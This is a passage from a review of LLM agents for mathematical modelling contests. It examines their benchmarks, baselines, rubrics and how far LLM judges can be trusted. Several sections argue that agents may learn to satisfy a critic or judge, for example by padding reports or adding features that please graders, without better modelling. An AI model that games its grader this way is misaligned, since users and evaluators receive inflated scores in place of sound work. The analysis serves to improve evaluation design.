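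In ReasModel, a coordinator assigns tasks to a modeller, a coder and a writer, which can work on different parts of the problem at the same time. Each worker receives a digest of the decisions so far and an index of the files, but not the others' full transcripts. Ren and colleagues warn that a writer that read those transcripts might report a method the modeller had considered and then dropped. Every data file or figure comes with a short record of the program that made it, the inputs and, where useful, the key numbers.

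In one example, the record for an epidemic simulation lists day 47 as the peak of infections. The writer must take the figure from the record, and the coordinator checks the finished report against it. This protects against invented or miscopied numbers but not against a faulty program, because the record and the report would then contain the same wrong day.

ReasModel also uses MM-Agent's library, but with stricter rules. The modeller must consult the library at least once for each part of the problem. To reject a suggested method, the modeller must quote the uses listed in the method's entry and explain why they do not fit. These rules partly make up for a search that only compares wording.

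### Three agents doing unfamiliar work

DS-Agent, the first of Liu and colleagues' adapted baselines, automates data science by finding similar solved problems and adapting their solutions. A data-science task usually comes with a dataset and a measure of success, such as the accuracy of predictions, but a modelling problem may have neither. Liu and colleagues kept DS-Agent's method of reasoning from past cases but do not say which cases they gave it. If it had no solved modelling problems to draw on, it lacked its main strength.

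Liu and colleagues do not make clear which system they mean by ResearchAgent. In the main text they describe an agent that automates machine-learning experiments. In the appendix they describe one that generates research ideas, which they combined with a machine-learning agent. Their reference list includes a separate publication for each. An agent that runs experiments can keep a change if the measured result improves, but an open-ended modelling task often provides no such measurement. They do not say what they used instead.

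Agent Laboratory was the closest match because it already reviewed literature, ran experiments and wrote a report. It had no collection of modelling methods, so Liu and colleagues let it search the preprint server arXiv for suitable ones. MM-Agent had a library prepared for this purpose, and nothing suggests that any of the baselines could use it.

The table gives average scores out of 10 on the 2021–2024 problems and the average resources used per problem. The score for MM-Agent with GPT-4o is the corrected value, 8.47.

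| Agent | Backbone | Score | Tokens | Cost | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Agent | GPT-4o | 7.86 | 198,186 | $0.77 | 17 min |
| ResearchAgent | GPT-4o | 7.74 | 170,732 | $0.67 | 8 min |
| Agent Laboratory | GPT-4o | 7.28 | 746,159 | $2.14 | 17 min |
| MM-Agent | GPT-4o | 8.47 | 240,877 | $0.88 | 15 min |
| DS-Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.77 | 341,432 | $0.46 | 117 min |
| ResearchAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.72 | 222,030 | $0.28 | 80 min |
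| Agent Laboratory | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.31 | 974,423 | $0.89 | 189 min |
| MM-Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.85 | 530,363 | $0.56 | 125 min |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. With GPT-4o, Agent Laboratory used three times as many tokens as MM-Agent and still scored lowest of the four, so using more does not guarantee a better score. The comparison with DS-Agent is less clear, because MM-Agent used 22% more tokens with GPT-4o and 55% more with DeepSeek-R1, where its lead was also larger. Liu and colleagues did not test DS-Agent with the extra tokens.

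Liu and colleagues also ran the agents on Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker model. MM-Agent scored 8.37, ResearchAgent 7.87 and DS-Agent 7.86. Agent Laboratory has no score because, they say, its workflow could not run efficiently on this model, and they add in a note that it failed because it demands too much skill at following instructions. They do not say where it failed, how often they tried or whether simpler instructions would have helped. The failure suggests that Agent Laboratory is less reliable on weaker models, but it is not evidence that its modelling is poor.

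### Six conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of two agents gives both the same backbone, the same tools and a similar budget. The grader should receive their work in the same form. The researchers should put similar effort into tuning each agent and run each one several times, because an agent's score can vary between runs. The table shows whether four of the studies meet these conditions. It leaves out the postgraduate-contest study, which compares language models rather than rival agents.

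| Condition | MM-Agent | ModelingAgent | ReasModel | TB-MathModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in its harness test |
| Same tools | No sign that baselines had the library | Yes for one baseline; none for the other | Same library as MM-Agent; plain model's tools not stated | Same container and software |
| Similar budget | Reported but not equal | Not reported | Output tokens and run time, against MM-Agent only | Same time limit; $2.54 to $272.80 for all 18 problems |
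| Same output format | Not clear | Yes, a report | Reports on its own benchmark; converted output on MM-Bench | Yes, one data file |
| Similar tuning | Changes to baselines only outlined | Prompts published for all; effort not stated | Changes to MM-Agent not described | Same task prompt; different reasoning settings |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Three per problem |

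Ren and colleagues say that MM-Bench scores a structured file rather than the finished report, so they had to convert ReasModel's work before scoring it. They warn that this may lose information. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they put the three baselines' work into the required format, and any information lost in the process would have lowered the baselines' scores.

Tuning is the hardest condition to check. Liu and colleagues print MM-Agent's prompts in full but give only a sentence or two on how they changed each baseline. They had much more reason to keep improving their own agent until it worked well than to do the same for the baselines.

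Qian and colleagues designed the better baseline. Their "tool agent" has the same web search, code execution and file tools as ModelingAgent, plus a planner, but no separate roles and no critic. ModelingAgent beat it with all seven backbone models, by an average of 17 points out of 100. The lead ranged from 4 points with Gemini 2.0 Thinking to 27 with Llama 3.1 70B, so testing only one model could have given a very different impression. The comparison does not separate the contribution of the roles from that of the critic.

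Wu and colleagues come closest to meeting all six conditions, but each entry in their main ranking pairs a model with a harness. Outside operators ran the top two entries, and Wu and colleagues rescored the saved answers under their own rules. When they ran a model at two reasoning settings, they kept the better result, which gives that model an extra chance at a high score.

### Critics that share the grader's criteria

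Revising a draft in response to criticism is good practice, but in these studies the critic may apply the same criteria as the judge. Qian and colleagues' critic and judge both use criteria drawn from the official contest commentaries. For example, the critic checks for sensitivity analysis, and the judge later gives credit for it. The tool agent got no such advice before the judge read its report.

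Choosing between drafts can make this worse. Suppose the critic's score depends equally on real quality and on features that only please graders, such as a confident tone. If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of three drafts will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that gain will come from the pleasing features. A judge that rewards the same features will count the whole gain as improvement.

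Qian and colleagues treat the critic's rising scores as evidence that their agent improves itself. But the agent revises its work to satisfy the critic, so the scores could rise without the modelling getting better. In one of their examples, the agent proposed a standard risk assessment for a project and received 12 points. It then added Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs, and received 14. The simulation helps only if there is good evidence for the range and likelihood of those inputs, and otherwise makes a guess look more precise than it is.

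Their human evaluation provides some support for the improvement, independent of the LLM judge. Twelve volunteers ranked solutions to the same problems without knowing which system had produced them. Judging by the published percentages, they made 24 rankings. With GPT-4o as the backbone, ModelingAgent came first in 11 and the tool agent in three. But each volunteer spent only about ten minutes on the evaluation, which is long enough to notice a convincing explanation but not to check the work behind it.

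MM-Agent overlaps most clearly with the judge in its instructions for writing up results. These require the agent to discuss data bias, model bias and ways to reduce them, and the judge scores whether the report identifies and corrects for both. COMAP's advice to students emphasises error analysis, sensitivity, strengths and weaknesses, so a sound report written for the contest might never discuss bias in those terms.

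This could explain much of Agent Laboratory's low score. It received only 5.56 for the dimension that combines a mark for results with a mark for bias. If the two count equally, a report with 9 for its results and 2 for ignoring bias would get 5.5. Adding a discussion of bias that raised the second mark to 7 would increase the dimension's score by 2.5 points and the overall score by about 0.6. Agent Laboratory would then match DS-Agent at about 7.9 without any change to its models. This is only a possibility, because Liu and colleagues do not publish the two marks separately. They could test it by adding one instruction to each baseline.

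The backbone model also affects how much of MM-Agent's lead comes from modelling. With GPT-4o, MM-Agent beat DS-Agent by 0.60 points overall. About four-fifths of that lead came from the scores for problem analysis and for results and bias, and only 0.05 points came from modelling rigour. With DeepSeek-R1, modelling rigour contributed 0.34 points of a 1.08-point lead, so the evidence that MM-Agent improves the modelling itself is much stronger with that model. Human experts also gave MM-Agent the highest scores, but they used the same four dimensions, including the one for bias.

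Liu and colleagues also tried MM-Agent on OptiBench, a set of optimisation problems with known answers. MM-Agent's code ran 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4o alone, but it got only 68.8% of the answers right, compared with GPT-4o's 66.8%. On MM-Bench, the MM-Agent harness had raised GPT-4o's score from 6.28 to 8.47. OptiBench supplies the variables and constraints, so it does not test the choice of a mathematical model. The OptiBench results suggest that the harness was much better at getting code to run than at getting the right answer.

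### ReasModel's 18-point lead

On MathModeling-Bench, which Ren and colleagues built themselves, ReasModel scored 75.51 out of 100 with GPT-5.6-Sol. The reported lead of 18.25 points is over GPT-5.6-Sol without an agent, which scored 57.26. MM-Agent scored 55.48. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ReasModel scored 70.87, the model without an agent 48.29 and MM-Agent 47.44.

MM-Agent thus did slightly worse than its own backbone in both cases. On MM-Bench, where it had added 2.2 points to GPT-4o, it added 0.9 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and only 0.05 to GPT-5.6-Sol. Newer models may already plan and check their work in ways that older models needed a harness for. MM-Agent may also have transferred poorly to MathModeling-Bench, which uses Chinese problem statements and original attachments. Either way, beating MM-Agent is no longer enough to show that a new agent is useful, and the agent should also beat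 its own backbone.

ReasModel does so, but it has an advantage. Ren and colleagues say that the benchmark matches the setting for which they designed the agent. The benchmark's judge is supposed to accept a number only if the report shows how it follows from the inputs, and ReasModel records where its numbers come from and puts its code in an appendix. Rewarding this is reasonable because readers need to be able to trace results, but a rival could do the same calculation correctly and lose marks for showing less of it.

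ReasModel's lead comes mainly from meeting the problem's requirements and from modelling quality, rather than from attractive pages. These two criteria make up 85% of the score and account for about 17 of the 18 points of the lead with GPT-5.6-Sol. ReasModel also won on MM-Bench, where it did not have the advantage of being tested on its own benchmark, scoring 8.19 against 7.68 for MM-Agent and 7.63 for the plain model. That is about 7% above the plain model, compared with 32% on MathModeling-Bench, although the scales differ and the conversion may have lowered ReasModel's score.

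Ren and colleagues report that, with GPT-5.6-Sol, ReasModel used 23.7% fewer output tokens than MM-Agent and took 32.6% less time. They do not count the tokens the agents read, which could be numerous when several workers consult the same files. They also do not give the plain model's cost, which a user would need to decide whether the extra 18 points are worth paying for.

The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the full system scored 70.87. The score fell to 64.65 without the records attached to files, to 60.70 when one agent did all the work in sequence, and to 58.12 with both changes. Even then, ReasModel scored almost 10 points higher than the plain model, with about 4 of those points coming from visual quality. The reduced version still had its quality checks, file indexes and, apparently, contest-specific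 writing instructions, so the test does not show which of these produced the remaining lead.

A criticism loop can improve the mathematics. One 2024 CUMCM problem is to decide which parts a manufacturer should inspect and when it should take defective products apart. ReasModel's first formula left out the value of components recovered from inside a subassembly. In a test case, this put the value of the recovered parts at 5.0 instead of 19.4. The agent found the error before the main calculation and corrected the formula. Its final cost, 139.778, agrees with the official example's 139.78. Ren and colleagues chose this example, and they do not say how often the checks catch such errors.

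### Separating better modelling from better reports

None of the ablations changes the report while keeping the model fixed. Researchers could do this by having ReasModel's writer report MM-Agent's results and MM-Agent's writer report ReasModel's. If the high scores followed the writer, the advantage would lie in the presentation, and if they followed the results, it would lie in the modelling or computing.

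Researchers could test the critic in a similar way. One version of the agent would have a critic that applies the usual criteria, another would have a critic that checks only for mathematical and coding errors, and a third would spend the same number of tokens on revision without a critic. If only the first scored well, the agent would probably be learning what the judge rewards. An easier first step would be to give every baseline the same report outline and instruction to discuss bias.

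Another option is a grader that is not given a report, as on TB-MathModel, where Wu and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four harnesses.

| Harness | Average score | Relative index |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | 59.81% | 1.000 |
| Claude Code | 59.83% | 1.081 |
| Codex | 59.84% | 1.085 |
| DeepSeek's own | 59.88% | 1.092 |

The scores differ by only 0.07 percentage points, yet the relative index rises by 9%. The index compares each problem's score, *s*, with the score *r* that the same model achieved in opencode. Apart from a special rule for problems on which *r* is already above 90%, it is

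index = 1 + average of (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The same gain therefore counts for more on a problem where the reference score is already high. If a harness raises one score from 80% to 90% and lowers another from 40% to 30%, the average stays at 60% but the index rises to 1.17. The gain closes half of the remaining gap on the first problem, while the loss widens the gap on the second by only a sixth. The other three harnesses are all measured against opencode, so a poor opencode run on an easy problem would make all three look better.

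The index can be misleading here. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code has the same index, 1.081, as the far more expensive Claude Fable 5.1, even though Fable's average score is more than three points higher. The average score is a better guide to whether the harness matters.

Even the average scores are puzzling, because they span only 0.07 points. Each harness's score varies by about 1.2 points from run to run, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 0.7, and the averages of four equally good harnesses would typically span about 1.4 points. If the runs were independent, a spread as small as 0.07 would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. Wu and colleagues do not explain the close agreement. Their conclusion that the model matters far more than the harness may well be right, but this test is weaker evidence for it than the tiny difference suggests.

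The result is also consistent with ReasModel's large lead, because all four harnesses are general-purpose tools for running an agent, and none adds a modelling library or a writing guide for contests. Researchers could compare the two findings directly by running ReasModel on TB-MathModel with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both teams have already used. The plain model trails ReasModel by 22.58 points when a judge reads the reports. If that gap disappeared when only the final numbers counted, most of ReasModel's advantage would probably come from what it writes about its results.

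## What the rubrics ask graders to score

How much good writing can raise a score depends on the rubric. MM-Bench's rubric covers general qualities that any contest paper should have, MathModeling-Bench's lists requirements written for each problem, and two other rubrics fall in between. The automatic grader doesn't run the agent's code under any of the four.

| Rubric | What graders score | Who wrote the criteria | What the automatic grader reads |
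|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Bench | Four general qualities | The researchers, citing COMAP's contest rules | The report, or a structured file in its place |
| ModelingJudge | Structure, completeness and four aspects of quality | The researchers, drawing on official judges' commentaries | The report |
| Postgraduate study | Three to five criteria for each of seven stages of every subtask | A language model, with experts checking | The report |
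| MathModeling-Bench | 282 requirements across 46 problems, plus modelling quality and appearance | A language model and human reviewers, from official marking criteria | The report, and images of some pages |

### Four general qualities

On MM-Bench, a report gets a mark from 1 to 10 for each of four qualities, and the overall score is the average. The mark for problem analysis depends on how clearly the report defines the problem and breaks it into parts. Modelling rigour covers the assumptions and how well the model represents the real situation. Practicality covers both usefulness and scientific validity, and the fourth mark covers both the results and the treatment of bias. Liu and colleagues chose the ten-point scale and equal weights themselves rather than taking them from COMAP.

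The rubric's wording can favour one way of working. For problem analysis, the grader must assess how sensibly the modeller split the problem into sub-problems. MM-Agent has a separate step for this, but a student team may split the problem well without describing how.

A fluent report loses few points for being wrong. If a coding error makes every number wrong, a grader who misses it takes off nothing, and one who notices might take five points off each of the rigour and results scores, which lowers the average by 2.5.

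The published scores suggest that a weakness in one area has little effect on the marks for others. On the 2021–2024 problems, GPT-4o without an agent averaged 3.86 for modelling rigour but 8.48 for practicality, even though the definition of practicality includes whether the mathematical model is theoretically sound. Practicality makes up a quarter of the total score, but it hardly separates GPT-4o alone from the prize-winning human teams, whose papers averaged 8.79. The best agent averaged 9.06.

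### Simulated experts

Qian and colleagues divide the marking more finely. In ModelingJudge, GPT-4o first marks a report's structure and whether it answers every part of the question. It then takes the roles of four experts: a modeller, a data analyst and two specialists chosen to suit the problem, such as an environmental scientist for a forestry problem. Each marks how well grounded the modelling, data and analysis are, and how innovative the solution is.

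Each of these four aspects has five items, marked from 0 to 1. The items for modelling are mathematical foundation, fit to the real world, technical sophistication, validation and implementation. The expert starts every item at 0 and must cite specific evidence for any increase. Some scores are also capped; for example, a report that does not document its data sources can get no more than 0.25 for data. The researchers average the scores across items and experts, then give equal weight to structure, completeness and the four aspects of quality.

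Under this arrangement, wrong formulas can lose a report fewer points than a lack of novelty. The prompt assigns 0 to an implementation with wrong formulas, but implementation is one of five items in one of six equally weighted scores, so it accounts for only 3.3 points out of 100. An alert grader would also lower related marks, such as the one for mathematical foundation. But a report that uses only standard methods can get no more than 0.25 for innovativeness, so it loses at least 12.5 points even if everything in it is correct. A coach would learn more from the regression that tests for momentum in the tennis problem, which is a standard method, than from an untested novel model.

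GPT-4o also seems to have marked more generously than instructed. Under the prompts, most solutions should score between 0.25 and 0.50, and perfect marks should be extremely rare. Yet ModelingAgent with DeepSeek-Chat averaged 92.11 out of 100 for modelling. If GPT-4o used only the five levels described in the prompt (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1), at least 68% of the marks in that average were perfect.

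The baselines knew broadly what the judge wanted, because their instructions list the main criteria, but they had no critic to check their drafts.

### Criteria for each stage of each subtask

Liu, Huang and colleagues argue that general criteria mostly measure presentation. They had a language model write criteria for each subtask of a problem, and experts then checked and revised them. The criteria cover seven stages: identifying the problem, formulating it, developing assumptions, constructing the model, solving it, writing the code and analysing the results. Each subtask has three to five criteria per stage, so a problem with four subtasks has 84 to 140 in total.

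The instructions forbid vague criteria, such as whether the aim is clear, and require high, middling and low marks to differ in ways a grader can check. One criterion for the radar problem is whether the solution accounts for the difference between how the problem measures angles and how standard mathematical functions do. A mistake there would put every target in the wrong place, and a grader with only general criteria might not think to check for it.

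The grader must quote evidence from the report and treat anything the report does not state as absent. It then chooses one of six levels, from fully met to completely unmet. A fluent report that names advanced methods but omits the equations will therefore lose many marks. But a wrong method may lose few marks if the report describes it in full, because the general definition of "fully met" requires only that the account be complete and reproducible. Some individual criteria do cover correctness, such as whether the code transforms the coordinates correctly, but the grader has to judge that by reading.

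Low marks for code are also hard to interpret because graders rely on the report. Among subtasks that scored below 8 out of 10 for code, between 58% and 89% had no usable code, depending on the model. Some of those agents may have had working programs but not included them in the report.

The researchers scored three flawed reports under their own rubric and one modelled on MM-Bench's. The averages below weight every general quality equally or, under the stage rubric, every stage and subtask equally.

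| Subject of the report | Main fault | General rubric | Stage rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking targets by radar | Code does not run, so nothing confirms the method works | 8.63 | 5.94 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | Replaces methods that the task prescribed | 9.25 | 4.96 |
| Progression of oedema (swelling) in patients | Lacks working code and some of the required outputs | 9.25 | 7.22 |

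The general rubric gives the last two reports the same score, while the stage rubric puts them more than two points apart. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the weakness of general criteria, so the cases do not show how often the two rubrics disagree this much.

Strength in one part of a report can offset failure in another in the overall average, although Liu, Huang and colleagues say it cannot. Their claim is true only of the separate stage scores. A report that scores 9 for each of the first four stages and 0 for solving, code and results averages 5.1. The radar report scored 0 for code on two of its four subtasks and still came close to 6 overall.

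The report on molecules shows how specific criteria can go wrong. The task set fixed thresholds for discarding variables and a sequence of statistical methods. The agent used adaptive thresholds and different methods, and scored 0.5 out of 10 for constructing the model on one subtask. The researchers agree that the alternatives were reasonable but object that the report never showed they were equivalent to the prescribed ones.

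The low mark is fair if the client insisted on those methods. Liu, Huang and colleagues say the requirement comes from the problem description, but such detailed instructions are unusual in an open-ended contest. A language model drafted the subtasks and may have added the instructions then. If so, the agent lost marks for departing from another model's plan rather than for failing to answer the question.

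### Weighted requirements from official criteria

Ren and colleagues began with the official marking criteria for each CUMCM problem. A language model turned these into a draft list of requirements, with quotations from the source. Reviewers then corrected errors, merged requirements that were too narrow and allowed for alternative methods. A program rescaled the weights to total 100. Each problem has between 2 and 12 requirements, with an average of about six, far fewer than in the postgraduate study.

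The judge reads the problem, the hidden requirements and the report, and decides how far the report meets each requirement. If requirement *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and the judge gives it a fulfilment score *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, the requirements score is

*R* = 100 × Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

The sums include only the requirements that apply to the method the report chose. If the judge returns no score for one of these requirements, that requirement counts as 0.

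The judge also scores modelling quality, *Q*, with the same criteria for every problem. Correctness of the solution counts for 25% of *Q*, problem understanding for 20%, validation and sensitivity for 20%, structure and logic for 15%, novelty for 10% and academic writing for 10%. For this score, the judge sees the report and a summary of the evidence from the requirements stage, so a mistake made there can carry over. A third score, *V*, covers visual quality, including the figures, tables, formulas and layout. The total is

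*S* = 0.50*R* + 0.35*Q* + 0.15*V*

A problem might have three requirements, weighted 50, 30 and 20. A report that fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third has *R* = 50 × 1 + 30 × 0.5 + 20 × 0 = 65. If it also gets 80 for modelling quality and 90 for visual quality, its total is 0.50 × 65 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 90 = 74.

A fluent but wrong report can lose more points here. The judge must be able to trace each number to its inputs, so a precise-looking figure or a statement that code ran does not count as evidence by itself. An unsupported result also reduces the credit for any forecast or decision that depends on it. If the judge found no support for the calculation worth 50 in the example, *R* would fall to 15 and the total to 49, even if the other two scores stayed the same.

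A report can still pass this test with a wrong answer, because a program that uses the wrong formula can have a clear path from inputs to outputs. The official criteria sometimes include numerical checks that would expose the error, but otherwise the judge has to find it by reading.

Presentation also has a substantial direct effect on the score, since structure, academic writing and visual quality together make up 23.75% of the total, compared with 8.75% for the general mark for correctness. The requirements also test correctness, so appearance does not necessarily matter more overall, but it can decide a close comparison. With GPT-5.6-Sol, MM-Agent beat the plain model on requirements (56.11 to 55.48) and modelling quality (54.84 to 53.17), but finished 1.78 points behind overall because it scored 54.90 for visual quality and the plain model scored 72.87. Without the visual score, and with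 the other two weights in the same proportion, MM-Agent would have been about a point ahead.

### Unexpected methods and padded reports

Ren and colleagues use conditional criteria to avoid penalising valid alternatives. If the official criteria accept either of two methods, a report that uses one correctly loses no points for leaving out the other. If the requirement worth 20 in the earlier example concerns a method the report didn't need, the judge removes it from the calculation, *R* becomes 65 / 80 × 100 = 81.25, and the total rises from 74 to about 82. Deciding whether a requirement applies can therefore affect the score as much as assessing the work.

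This helps only with alternatives that somebody foresaw. The judge has no instruction to accept an agent's sound approach if the official criteria omit it and the reviewers did not consider it. Requirements that describe what a solution must achieve, rather than how, would allow more approaches. For instance, a requirement that the plan stay within budget does not depend on the choice of algorithm.

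Long lists of criteria can also encourage agents to pad their reports. An agent that doesn't know which analyses will earn credit can include as many as possible, since extra material doesn't lower its requirements score. It might fit two incompatible models and report both, leaving the client to choose. The incentive may be even stronger in the postgraduate study, where up to 140 criteria give an agent many chances to gain marks by adding a paragraph.

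Ren and colleagues recognise this risk and expect the visual score to catch some padding, because padded reports tend to have dense text and repetitive pages. They acknowledge that the score does not measure conciseness directly. It is also incomplete, because the judge sees images of at most 15 pages, with priority for those with figures and tables. ReasModel's report on the factory-inspection problem has 44 pages, so the judge would see about a third of them and could easily miss the most padded ones. COMAP's 25-page limit addresses padding more directly.

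Requiring evidence can also make reports longer, because an agent has good reason to include every intermediate table and program in case the grader asks where a number came from. Putting the code and data in a separate file would keep the report short, but the grader would then have to open that file.

### One flawed report under two rubrics

Suppose an agent solves the tennis problem by computing the running index of form described in the opening section. It explains why serving matters, plots the index for the Wimbledon final and finds long swings. The graphs look similar for two other matches and when the agent changes how quickly old points lose weight. The agent concludes that momentum is real and advises coaches to slow the game down when a player's index falls. It also warns that data from one tournament may be biased.

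The report is clear and looks careful, but swings in the index can arise by chance, so none of the graphs tests the coach's claim.

A grader using MM-Bench's rubric could easily give it 9 for problem analysis, 7 for rigour, 9 for practicality and 8 for results and bias, for an overall score of 8.25 out of 10. These marks are close to the averages for MM-Agent with GPT-4o on the 2021–2024 problems.

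MathModeling-Bench does not include this problem, but its method is easy to apply. The weights and marks below are illustrative, and the requirements follow COMAP's problem statement.

| Requirement | Weight | Fulfilment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the flow of play and show who is doing better | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Assess the claim that swings are random | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict swings and advise coaches | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
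| Test the model on other matches | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The report scores 45 for requirements, 60 for modelling quality and 85 for visual quality, for a total of about 56 out of 100. Because the test is missing, the report loses all the credit for assessing the coach's claim and most of the credit for its advice, which relies on the same unsupported conclusion.

But this lower score depends on the judge noticing the flaw. A judge that accepted the graphs as proof might give full marks for both the coach's claim and the advice. The requirements score would then be 90 and the total about 79, and the mark for modelling quality would probably rise too.

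More precise wording would help, such as requiring the report to compare the observed swings with those in simulated matches where every point is independent. A judge could then hardly accept the graphs. But a judge that read the requirement literally might also reject a report that used regression to test whether form predicts the next point, which would answer the coach equally well.

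## How far the judges can be trusted

A rubric works only as well as the judge who applies it. Researchers check a language-model judge by having people or other language models score some of the same reports. These checks mainly test reliability, or whether different judges give the same report similar marks. Validity, or whether the marks measure the quality of the modelling, is harder to test. If three judges all mistake the graphs in the flawed tennis report for proof of momentum and give it 8 out of 10, their marks are reliable but not valid.

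### Same order, different marks

Suppose an expert gives three reports 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a language model gives them 7, 7.5 and 8. A rank correlation compares only the order of the marks. It equals 1 when two judges rank the reports identically, about 0 when their rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Here it is 1, although the expert gave the first report a poor mark and the language model gave it a fairly good one.

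ICC(2,1), a form of intraclass correlation, also depends on the marks themselves. It treats the mark that rater *j* gives report *i* as a sum:

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α*ᵢ is how far report *i* lies above or below it, *β*ⱼ is how generous rater *j* is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is everything else. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the reports. For *n* reports and *k* raters, it is

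ICC(2,1) = (*R* − *E*) / [*R* + (*k* − 1)*E* + (*k*/*n*)(*C* − *E*)]

*R* measures the variation between the reports' average marks, *C* the variation between the raters' averages, and *E* the remaining variation. In the example, *R* = 3.125, *C* = 18.375 and *E* = 1.125, so the ICC is 2 / 15.75, or about 0.13. The "2" in the name means the raters are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, and the "1" means the figure applies to a single rater's marks.

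Two differences pull the figure down. The language model marks 3.5 points higher on average, and its marks span one point where the expert's span four. With the same gap in level but the expert's spread (5.5, 7.5 and 9.5), the ICC would be 0.40. With the expert's average but the narrow spread (3.5, 4 and 4.5), it would be 0.57. For two raters and a fairly large number of reports, the formula simplifies to

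ICC ≈ 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *d*²)

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between their marks, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *d* is the gap between their averages.

To rank several agents, a judge only needs to put their reports in the right order, so being equally generous to all of them doesn't affect the result. Calling agents "near-expert" also requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Comparing agents with students requires a judge that is equally generous to both groups, and neither statistic can confirm this if the sample contains only agents' reports. A judge could rank those reports perfectly but score each one a point too high while scoring student papers accurately, which could place the agents ahead of students who did better work.

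### Two human graders and GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks for MM-Bench with those of two people on the 2025 problems. Their human graders had all earned at least an Honorable Mention in a modelling contest. The paper gives a rank correlation for each of the four qualities in its rubric, but not the number of reports graded. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals that assume 24 reports, one from each of four agents on each of six problems.

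| Quality | Between the two humans | Between GPT-4o and the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Problem analysis | 0.75 (0.49 to 0.88) | 0.51 (0.13 to 0.76) |
| Modelling rigour | 0.48 (0.10 to 0.74) | 0.71 (0.43 to 0.87) |
| Practicality | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.90) | 0.79 (0.56 to 0.90) |
| Results and bias | 0.76 (0.52 to 0.89) | 0.57 (0.22 to 0.79) |

The figures are evidence that GPT-4o's rankings partly agree with human ones. But the intervals overlap in every row, so a sample of this size can't establish that GPT-4o agrees with people less than they agree with each other on problem analysis, or more on rigour. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals suggest, because reports on the same problem are not independent.

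Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower agreement with the humans on problem analysis and results to the subjectivity of such judgements. But subjectivity does not easily explain it, because the two humans agreed well with each other on both. If the gap is real, GPT-4o was probably rewarding something the humans were not. The humans agreed least on rigour, the quality closest to modelling skill, so there may have been no clear human standard for GPT-4o to match.

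Pooling reports from several agents can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. If people usually prefer MM-Agent's reports to Agent Laboratory's, a judge that gives every MM-Agent report 9 and every Agent Laboratory report 7 will produce scores that correlate well with people's, even if it cannot tell a good MM-Agent report from a bad one.

The larger gap is that Liu and colleagues report human marks for MM-Agent and the three baseline agents, but none for the student papers. The human marks therefore give some support to MM-Agent's lead over the other agents, but the only evidence for its lead over the students is GPT-4o's marks.

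### What the gap between 0.012 and 0.673 means

The postgraduate-contest study reports a much worse result for the same kind of rubric. Liu, Huang and colleagues had their three medal-winning students mark language models' reports, criterion by criterion, for each stage of each subtask. The ICC(2,1) with the students' overall judgements was 0.673 for an automatic judge using the stage-specific criteria, but 0.012 for one using four general qualities, as on MM-Bench.

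The general scores mostly stayed between 6.5 and 8.5, even when a report had obvious faults at some stage. The stage scores were more spread out. In each of the seven stages, including code, the median ICC between automatic and expert marks passed the usual threshold for good reliability. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the general rubric has virtually no alignment with expert judgement and that their own captures modelling quality far better.

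The comparison favours their method, because the experts scored the same items as the automatic judge that used it. If an expert and a language model both check whether a report converts radar angles correctly, they have a good chance of giving it the same mark. The general judge scored four qualities that the experts were not asked to score. Its scores agreed much better with human scores in the MM-Agent study, where the humans used the same four qualities, although that study measured rank correlation and covered different reports.

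Differences in level and spread also lower the general rubric's ICC. Suppose the experts' scores averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the general scores averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated, the simplified formula would give only

ICC ≈ 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.19

The general rubric could not have done well on this test, because with a two-point gap between the averages, even a perfect correlation would give an ICC of only 0.19. But its ICC was 0.012, which implies a correlation of only about 0.06. For the gap alone to explain an ICC that low, the averages would have to differ by about nine points, which is hardly possible on a ten-point scale. So the general judge probably ranked the reports badly as well as marking them generously.

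How far the measured correlation of 0.06 could be from the true value depends on the number of reports, which the researchers do not give. With a sample of 20, the true value could be almost 0.5. The researchers also do not report which language model did the automatic marking, or how closely the three experts agreed with one another. An ICC of 0.673 would be excellent if two experts typically reached 0.7, but less impressive if they reached 0.95.

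A fairer experiment would use three groups of experts. One would apply the stage criteria, another the four general qualities, and a third would give each report a single overall mark without a rubric. If the stage-specific judge also came closer to the third group's marks, the case for it would be much stronger. The three flawed reports described earlier suggest it might, but the researchers picked them to illustrate the point.

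### People ranking agents against students

Qian and colleagues did have people compare agents with students. In the blind rankings described earlier, volunteers ranked four solutions to each problem: a top human solution and one each from ModelingAgent, the tool agent and a plain language model, all using GPT-4o. The volunteers had backgrounds in computer science or mathematics, and 60% had taken part in modelling contests.

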